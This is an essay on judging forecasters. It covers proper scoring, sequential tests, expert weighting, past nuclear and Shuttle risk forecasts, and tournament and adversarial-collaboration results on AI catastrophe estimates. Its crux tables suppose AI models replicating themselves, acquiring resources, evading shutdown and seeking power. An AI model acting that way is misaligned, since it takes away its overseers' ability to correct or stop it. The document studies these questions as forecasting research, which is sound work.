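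*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a disaster have a reason to exaggerate the risk, since nobody will check their false alarms. Scoring only the cases where no disaster happened would be just as misleading, because a forecaster who always says 0% would get a perfect score.

The remedy is to select cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. We can fairly check every forecast of 80%, because if the forecaster is honest and well informed, about 80% of those events should happen. Fixing the list of questions in advance also helps. For forecasts of quantities, such as the number of deaths, some proper scores give extra weight to extreme outcomes without leaving out the others. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster again ranked first under these scores. But in most of the experiments by Lerch and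 colleagues, tests using them were no better at identifying the right forecaster than tests using ordinary scores.

### Keeping score as the outcomes arrive

Forecasts about AI will resolve over decades, and people will want to check the scores along the way. Standard significance tests assume that the analyst decided in advance how many outcomes to collect. Someone who keeps checking, and stops when the difference between two forecasters' scores looks significant, will too often conclude that one is better when it isn't. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated this and found that tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them up to 15% of the time.

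Their alternative works like a bet. Suppose we start with $1 and bet against the claim that each event in a series has at least a 10% chance, using a rival forecast of 1%. We multiply our money by 1.1 each time an event doesn't happen and by 0.1 each time one does. If the chance is 10%, we break even on average (0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1), and if it is higher, we lose money on average. So if the claim is true, the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often we look. If none of the first 32 events happens, we pass $20 and can reject the claim.

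That would show only that 10% is too high. To show that the 1% forecaster has the better Brier score, we would have to show that the true probability is below 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. The bet for this pays less, multiplying our money by only 1.048 on each question without an event, so it would take 65 such questions. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that such tests, because they let us stop at any time, are generally less likely to detect a real difference than a test with a fixed number of questions. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses the same approach to test whether a single forecaster is well calibrated.

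Henzi and Ziegel's test also starts from a strong claim, that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every question. Rejecting it shows only that the other was better at some point, which is rarely surprising. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead estimate the average gap between two forecasters' scores. They update the estimate after every outcome and give it an interval each time, with a 95% chance that all the intervals are correct.

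Choe and Ramdas tried this on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds. The intervals clearly favoured the betting odds only after about 10,000 games. The rival camps on AI should need far fewer questions because they disagree much more than two competent baseball forecasters do, but baseball is easier to score because each game produces a winner.

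Long deadlines are also a problem, because the simple version of the bet requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast is made, and forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 overlap. Choe and Ramdas offer an extension for outcomes that arrive late, but it still requires waiting for them.

### Weighting experts by their test results

Scores can also set each expert's weight in a combined estimate. The best-known method is the Classical Model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke published in 1991. Researchers have used it for volcanic hazards, the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise, and other subjects with little data.

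The analyst begins with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, used past changes in food prices as seeds for estimates of future ones. For each quantity, an expert gives low, middle and high figures, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high figures, and 5% above the high figure.

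The calibration score measures how well the actual shares *s*ₖ match these expected shares *p*ₖ over *N* seed questions:

*T* = 2*N* × sum of *s*ₖ × ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, according to the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off, in which case the weight is zero.

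With 20 seed questions, about two true values should fall outside an expert's low-to-high range. An expert with two values below the range, two above it, and eight inside it on each side of the middle figure gets a calibration score of 0.62. An expert with four below, four above, and six inside on each side gets 0.006. If their ranges were equally informative, the first expert would get about 100 times the weight of the second, so this method can give most of a panel almost no weight.

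There is some evidence that the scores reflect real knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers scored significantly better than students on technical questions. But the paper criticises the studies that compared Cooke's weights with a simple average, because they judged the results with Cooke's own formula and on the same seed questions used to set the weights, which gave Cooke's method an unfair advantage.

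Other critics object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, and that different seed questions can produce very different weights. Calleo (2026) adds in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the formula treats the seed questions as independent. If an analyst asks about food prices in ten countries and a war raises all of them, a careful expert will miss all ten because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations with correlated questions, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

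An analyst who wanted to use Cooke's method for AI catastrophe would first need good seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) ranks questions about the future above questions about the past, and distinguishes questions in the experts' own field from less closely related ones. Next year's benchmark scores or reported losses from cybercrime would be reasonable choices. The answers would show which experts give ranges that are too narrow. But the standard format tests no probability below 5%, so an expert could score perfectly without being able to tell whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 0.01%.

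## Past forecasts checked against what happened

Experts forecast wars, accidents and new technologies long before anyone surveyed them about AI catastrophe. Many of those forecasts have reached their deadlines, so we can check how accurate they were and whether they distinguished the events that happened from those that didn't.

### Political experts over one to five years

Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, including government officials, professors and journalists. Most covered the next one to five years and were about matters such as changes of leader, government policy and the economy. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

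The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience in their field. Yet according to Collins's notes on the book, *Expert Political judgment*, they barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance. Experts who could tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones should have beaten that person easily, unless poor calibration cancelled out most of that advantage.

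For example, if each outcome happens a third of the time, someone who always says 33% gets a Brier score of 0.222. An expert with a resolution of 0.05 and a calibration error of 0.04 would get 0.212, barely better. Another expert with a resolution of only 0.01 and perfect calibration would get the same score. The first expert could improve a great deal by making less extreme forecasts, while the second expert would need to know more about politics.

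The experts were more accurate than a group of Berkeley undergraduates but had trouble beating a simple rule that extended past frequencies into the future. Those with more years of experience were no more accurate than the rest. Those who appeared most in the news media did especially badly, which is a reason not to give a p(doom) extra weight just because the person who stated it is famous.

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject the conclusion, drawn by some reviewers of the book, that experts might as well guess at random. They add that the book had no data on forecasts beyond five years, so it couldn't show whether longer ones were hopeless.

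### Nuclear states and moving borders over 25 years

To test longer-range forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues went back to questions Tetlock had asked on the side in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters estimated the probability that each listed country would openly declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast whether particular borders would change or regions secede. The last deadlines passed in 2022.

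The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They counted forecasters who had specialised in the subject as experts, and compared them with well-educated forecasters who had not. The table shows results averaged over all three periods.

| Subject | Forecasters | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | Experts | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
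| Nuclear status | Non-experts | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Borders | Experts | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.097 |
| Borders | Non-experts | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts were much more accurate than the non-experts, almost entirely because of better discrimination. Both groups were well calibrated, so checking calibration alone would have shown almost no difference between them, but the experts' resolution was twice as high. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

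Specialist knowledge didn't improve forecasts about borders. As deadlines became more distant, accuracy on border questions also fell about two and a half times as fast. Expertise can therefore help forecasters tell which events are more likely to happen over 25 years, but success in one field is weak evidence of success in another, even when both concern international politics.

The nuclear result also depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status between 1988 and 2022, and most of these changes counted several times because the researchers asked about the same countries in both 1988 and 1997, and about overlapping periods. The 1988 sample included four nuclear experts and the 1997 sample included 11.

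The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. The study can show that experts recognised North Korea as a greater risk than Sweden, but not whether they could tell a 4% chance from a 0.04% one.

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

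| Period | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the experts got a better (lower) Brier score than the other group, 0.01 compared with 0.06. But 25 years without nuclear war is only about 1.09 times as likely under an estimate of 11% as under one of 18% (0.89 compared with 0.82). If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have had the worse score, 0.85 compared with 0.73. The experts' better actual record also doesn't help much with the next century, because the two groups gave almost the same 100-year estimate.

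### A survey of nuclear attack within ten years

In late 2004 and early 2005, the American senator Richard Lugar sent a survey to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported that 79 of them estimated the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their average estimate was 29.2%, and the median was 20%.

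No attack happened. That proves the four people who had answered 100% wrong, but it is only weak evidence against the average estimate of 29.2%, which implied a 70.8% chance of no attack. A rival estimate of 1% implied a 99% chance, so the outcome favours it over the average by only 1.4 to one.

In an illustrative, related calculation in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) treated the spread of the experts' answers as a starting belief and updated it on the fact that nothing had happened. The average fell from 29.2% to 23.2%, so an observer who began with the experts' views would still have put the risk for another such decade above one in five.

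Yet Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor. The survey had also asked about biological, chemical and radiological attacks by terrorists, and none of the four kinds of attack had occurred by the time of their analysis. (A government's use of chemical weapons, as in Syria, wouldn't count.) They calculate how often someone would see no attacks in four five-year periods if each period had the same risk:

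| Chance of an attack in each period | Chance of none in four periods |
|---|---|
| 5% | 81% |
| 15% | 52% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 55% | 4% |

They conclude that the vast majority of experts should have answered no more than about 10%. That is too harsh on someone who said 15%, since the result had a 52% chance if that answer was right, and so is no sign of a mistake. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same in later periods, which the experts hadn't said. It is good evidence only against answers above 50%.

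Combining the four kinds of attack gives a somewhat stronger test. The average ten-year estimates were 29.2% for nuclear, 32.6% for biological, 30.5% for chemical and 39.8% for radiological attacks. If the four were independent, the chance of avoiding them all would have been 20%. Lugar pointed out that they weren't independent and put the combined risk as high as 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of no attack. The quiet decade therefore suggests that the estimates were too high but doesn't prove it.

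The experts' forecasts of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons were more revealing. On average, they expected four more within ten years, and 60 of the 77 who answered said between two and five. Tetlock and colleagues record only one new openly declared nuclear power between 2005 and 2022, North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006. If countries had joined independently at an average rate of four per decade, the chance of one or none joining in ten years would have been about 9%. Unless several countries built weapons secretly, the experts expected far more proliferation than there was.

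The survey's estimates also did little to distinguish one danger from another. Booker and colleagues calculate that the type of weapon and the length of the period together accounted for only 8% of the variation in the answers. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between respondents. Many respondents also seem to have answered 50%, some perhaps to mean "I don't know". The range from 50% to 59% contained 12.3% of all answers, about three times as many as the ranges just above and below.

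Lugar had warned that his survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cited the survey, 105 of which contained no criticism of its methods or results.

### When one accident is enough

A single disaster is much stronger evidence against a very low estimate than a decade without one is against a high estimate. Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported these figures.

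NASA lost *Challenger* on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000 on the managers' estimate and 22% on the engineers', so the accident favoured the engineers' estimate by almost 900 to one. NASA lost *Columbia* in 2003, and the programme ended with two losses in 135 flights. The chance of at least two was about one in a million on the managers' estimate and 39% on the engineers'.

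The record of forecasts about nuclear reactors is less clear. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, commissioned by the US government, estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Many people took the accident as proof that the study was badly wrong.

But American power reactors have now run for a combined 5,000 years or so with that one meltdown. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of exactly one meltdown was about 19%. If the true risk was ten times higher, the chance was about 21%. The American record therefore can't distinguish between the two levels of risk.

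The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 suggest a higher worldwide risk than the study estimated. They are an imperfect test, though, because the study analysed two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. One tsunami caused all three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima, so they don't count as three independent failures.

The Shuttle accidents showed which of two risk estimates was more accurate because the estimates differed by a factor of 1,000 and NASA kept flying missions that tested them. The XPT's superforecasters and experts differ by a factor of about eight on the probability of human extinction from AI, and nobody can test their estimates through repeated trials.

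### Ninety-five predictions of when AI would arrive

Early checks of AI forecasts mainly covered predictions of when AI would arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 such predictions. They reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another considerably and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the 2012 paper's comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong because of an error in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. People who cite the 2012 paper to show that AI experts know no more than anyone else are therefore relying on a result that its authors no longer defend. The correction doesn't show that the experts were accurate, and they still disagreed with one another.

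Published predictions aren't a fair sample of expert opinion either. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that they lean towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It still calls them "potentially fairly informative", though less reliable than many other kinds of prediction.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Someone who predicted "human-level AI by 2000" may never have said which tasks it had to perform. Open Philanthropy notes that even a precise long-range forecast can become impossible to check if, for example, a government stops collecting the statistics needed to score it. Tournament organisers avoid some of these problems by writing the rules for resolving each question in advance.

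### What the tournament's forecasters got right and wrong

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its first study of accuracy in the XPT. It covered the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about how well language models would do on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). Another was about when AI would achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

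| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts came closer on all four outcomes. As a rough guide, the Olympiad result alone favours their forecasts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four gives about 65 to one, but the outcomes weren't independent, because they all depended on how quickly AI systems improved. The true ratio is probably much closer to 3.7 to one.

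Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

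In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate about AI but less accurate about these climate technologies. AI experts may have understood their field unusually well. Or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be the one that moved quickly. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right.

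Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Such questions are a poor test of who would notice a catastrophe coming.

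Combining the forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. A median also can't correct an error that most of the group shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

### Could 38 questions have revealed a link?

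The study also tested whether participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100. A large difference in either direction would have been some reason to prefer the more accurate participants' view. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This could mean that no connection exists, or that the test was too weak to find one. With 169 participants, a correlation needs to be about 0.15 or more to count as significant at the usual level. Luck in people's accuracy scores would make a real correlation look smaller:

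observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that reflects lasting differences in skill. It depends on the number of questions each person answered, *k*, and on the average correlation, *c*, between people's scores on one question and their scores on another:

reliability = *kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would be well worth knowing about. The table shows how often a study of 169 people would detect it under different assumptions.

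| Questions per person | Value of *c* | Reliability | Expected correlation | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.05 | 67% | 0.24 | 90% |
| 38 | 0.01 | 28% | 0.16 | 54% |
| 12 | 0.05 | 39% | 0.19 | 68% |
| 12 | 0.01 | 11% | 0.10 | 25% |

The values of *c* are guesses, but the lower rows may be realistic. The organisers asked participants to work on only some of the tournament's questions, so many of them probably answered far fewer than 38 of the resolved questions. The study would probably have detected a strong link but could easily have missed a moderate one.

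Mixing subjects weakens the test further. Someone who foresaw AI progress but wrongly expected cheap hydrogen would get a middling score, even if only their AI forecasts were relevant to AI risk. Scoring the AI forecasts separately would avoid this, but the four AI outcomes in the table above are too few to measure a person's skill reliably.

The participants' short-run record so far gives no good reason to prefer either the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk or the experts' higher ones. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

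### Newer forecasts of AI progress

LEAP's panellists started forecasting in 2025, when they could already see how far language models had come, but some of their early forecasts were still too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score on its "hard" section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

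After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the experts' forecast for the end of 2030 came true about five years early. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it had solved five. The four leading models had previously solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. A system that would solve 20% of similar problems in the long run has about a 16% chance of solving at least five of the 15. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because it was about the best score achieved, even if luck contributed. But the result is weaker evidence about how much AI's underlying ability had improved.

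The research organisation METR estimates how long a software task AI can complete, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked how long a task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already above the public's median and close to the other two medians. More than seven months of the year remained, and the final figure can only stay the same or rise, so these forecasts are much more likely to be too low than too high.

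In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but that is no longer always the case. When LEAP asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success, the superforecasters' median was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

### Accuracy about progress and accuracy about harm

The XPT's resolved questions about AI concerned its progress. They are much better evidence about who understands AI's capabilities than about who understands its dangers, because a person can be right about how quickly AI will improve and wrong about how much damage it will do.

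Underestimating progress could still lead someone to underestimate the danger. Suppose someone accepts the LEAP experts' median estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2050, which are 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. If they consider only those two speeds and give rapid progress a 10% chance, their overall estimate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.4%. If new benchmark results persuade them that rapid progress has a 50% chance, their estimate rises to 3%, and it would reach only 5% if they became certain of rapid progress.

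That change is large, but much smaller than the more than 150-fold gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's "concerned" and "skeptical" groups. Most of a gap that large must come from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, which the benchmark questions don't test.

The older forecasts erred in both directions, so they don't show whether to raise or lower an estimate of harm. Lugar's experts expected too many new nuclear powers, while NASA's managers thought the Shuttle was far safer than it was. People can cite the first case to argue that AI experts exaggerate, or the second to argue that AI companies are complacent, but neither case justifies multiplying or dividing today's estimates by any particular number.

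Forecasts of harm are also harder to judge because people may act on them and prevent the harm. Lugar published his survey partly to strengthen efforts to stop weapons from spreading. If it helped prevent an attack, the experts could have been right about the danger in 2005 and still have looked wrong ten years later. Benchmark forecasts rarely have this problem, since few people try to stop AI systems from solving mathematics problems.

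LEAP's questions about cybercrime will provide some evidence of how well forecasters can predict a kind of damage that AI may increase, because the FBI publishes the losses reported to it each year. But those totals also include ordinary fraud and theft, and even a year of very high losses would be far less harmful than the death of a tenth of humanity.

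## Can near-term events decide between high and low estimates?

High and low estimates of AI catastrophe may be easier to test against lesser events that could happen sooner. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly such an event favours one view over another:

likelihood ratio = *P*(observation | view A) / *P*(observation | view B)

To update, an observer multiplies the odds between the two views by this ratio, so a ratio of 4 raises someone's confidence in view A from 50% to 80%. If both views gave the event the same probability, the ratio is 1, and the event gives no reason to favor either view, however dramatic it is. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 50% that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Judged by those medians, neither group will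 gain credibility over the other, whatever the outcome.

### Ten quiet years

Take the institute's "concerned" and "skeptical" groups, with their estimates of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and suppose that ten years pass without one. The simplest assumption is a constant yearly hazard, meaning that the danger is the same in every year. The groups gave their estimates in 2023, 77 years before 2100, so their chances of ten quiet years are:

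concerned: (1 − 0.20)^(10/77) = 97.1%

skeptical: (1 − 0.0012)^(10/77) = 99.98%

Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the skeptics by a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, which would raise an undecided observer's confidence that they are right from 50% to 50.7%. A concerned person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would fall from 20% to 17.6%, but only because ten of the dangerous years had passed.

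The answer changes if the danger is concentrated early or late:

| When the 20% risk falls | Chance of ten quiet years | Ratio favouring the skeptics | Concerned estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All within ten years | 80% | 1.25 | 0% |
| Half within ten years | 90% | 1.11 | 11.1% |
| Evenly, at a constant hazard | 97.1% | 1.03 | 17.6% |
| One percentage point within ten years | 99% | 1.01 | 19.2% |

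Even in the first row, the evidence is weak. Survival to 2100 would favour the skeptics by only 1.25 to one, and a shorter period without catastrophe cannot favour them more strongly. Ten years without catastrophe would still end the argument in practice for the first row, because a person who had expected all the danger within those years would expect none afterwards.

Probably few of the concerned participants held that view, since their median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045. If most of their 20% probability falls around then or later, a quiet decade from 2023 is close to the last row of the table. Stronger evidence would have to come from events other than the catastrophe.

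### Eight weeks of argument

The institute looked for such events in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the 22 participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The institute recruited them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, and through a wider search.

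An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This strict threshold explains only part of the gap, because the median estimates were still 32% and 1% for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years.

The organisers tried to correct some of the XPT's weaknesses. They paid participants by the hour, gave the skeptics background reading on AI risk, and arranged video calls every two weeks that each paired a skeptic with a concerned participant. On the calls, each person summarised the other's view, and then they looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers started with about 250 ideas for questions. They chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for forecasts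 of about an hour.

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public responding more to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each group could summarise the other's main arguments much as the other group did. The disagreement is therefore unlikely to be due to ignorance of those arguments, although some participants still felt misunderstood.

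### What one answer is worth

To find out how much a crux matters to someone, we need their estimate of catastrophe after each possible answer. These estimates must average out to what the person believes now:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(yes) × *P*(catastrophe | yes) + *P*(no) × *P*(catastrophe | no)

Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, gives a warning sign a 25% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise the estimate to 32% if it appeared. If it doesn't appear, the estimate must fall to 16%, because 0.25 × 32% + 0.75 × 16% = 20%. The expected size of the change, whether up or down, is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 percentage points. The expected net change is zero, because someone who expected their estimate to rise on average should already have raised it.

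For the same reason, a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later raising it above 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured each question's value on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a rise from 15% to 18%. They also compared each question's value with that of learning for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe. For the median participant, the most informative question was worth 5.3% of that maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% in the skeptical group.

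Whether a question would bring two people closer together is a separate matter. The best one for this was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would reach a particular conclusion by the end of 2030. It would have to conclude that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off "in the wild". Of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the pair with the median result had the aliases Blake and Yael:

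| | Blake (skeptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22.2% chance of yes. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on their logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

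Nearly all of that narrowing comes from Yael and Blake's disagreement about the crux. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap hardly changes, because she doesn't expect her own estimate to rise or fall on average. If Blake's 15% is right, the gap shrinks by an expected 1.8 points, mostly because the warning sign probably wouldn't appear and Yael would lower her estimate. So, on average, Yael's estimate would fall slightly and Blake's would stay almost the same.

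The study may also have missed better questions. The Forecasting Research Institute invited readers to propose some, but pointed out that when people disagree this much, there probably isn't a single question that would greatly reduce the gap, because such a question would already have brought them closer.

### Questions due by 2030

The table gives each group's median probability for some of the study's questions. The last two columns treat each median as one forecaster's view. In every row, a yes answer favours the concerned group's forecast and a no answer favours the skeptics'.

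| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptical | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that leading models can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 1.3 |
| AI kills large, increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 0.25% | 20 | 1.05 |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 8 | 4.5 |
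| The computing needed to match the best AI in a major field falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of catastrophe has halved | 20% | 3% | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 | 1.4 |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 6 | 1.4 |
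| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 5.8 | 1.1 |

A single "no" answer in the first row would be slightly stronger evidence for the skeptics than humanity surviving to 2100. But it would only be evidence that they are better at forecasting what an evaluator will find.

The testing question separates the groups best overall, because either answer would be fairly strong evidence about which group understood American policy. Yet neither answer would change the median estimate of catastrophe in either group. A yes to the question about alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would favour the concerned group's forecast by almost seven to one, but it would also cut that group's median estimate of catastrophe to 6%. The median skeptic would not change their estimate. By the study's estimate, this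 question would on balance widen the gap between the groups more than any other, because the more likely answer is no, which would leave the concerned group more worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group would be strongly influenced by people it already trusted. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and the concerned group's was whether alignment researchers would. Following such people would be sensible if new evidence had changed their minds, but neither question identifies that evidence.

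The medians come from small groups and can be unstable. On a nearly identical version of the METR question, the concerned group gave 40% in ten-minute forecasts but 25% in forecasts that took about an hour. That change would reduce the ratio for a yes from 40 to 25. We also can't multiply the ratios in the table, because the events aren't independent. The study didn't ask what participants would believe after a combination of answers.

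The institute leaves open how much a group's success on these questions should raise the credibility of its forecasts for 2100. Results from the XPT help little here, because forecasters' accuracy on its resolved questions had no clear correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

### Disagreements that 2030 won't reach

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would then displace people as the main force shaping the future. The skeptics' median date was 2450, four centuries after the concerned group's.

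The skeptics expected the delay because important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind software, and society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. They gave that last outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

The gap shrank when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a thousand years. The set included extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

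| When the first bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Much of the dispute is therefore about timing and severity. If AI becomes steadily more capable until 2030, that would not contradict the view of a skeptic who expects trouble in the 23rd century.

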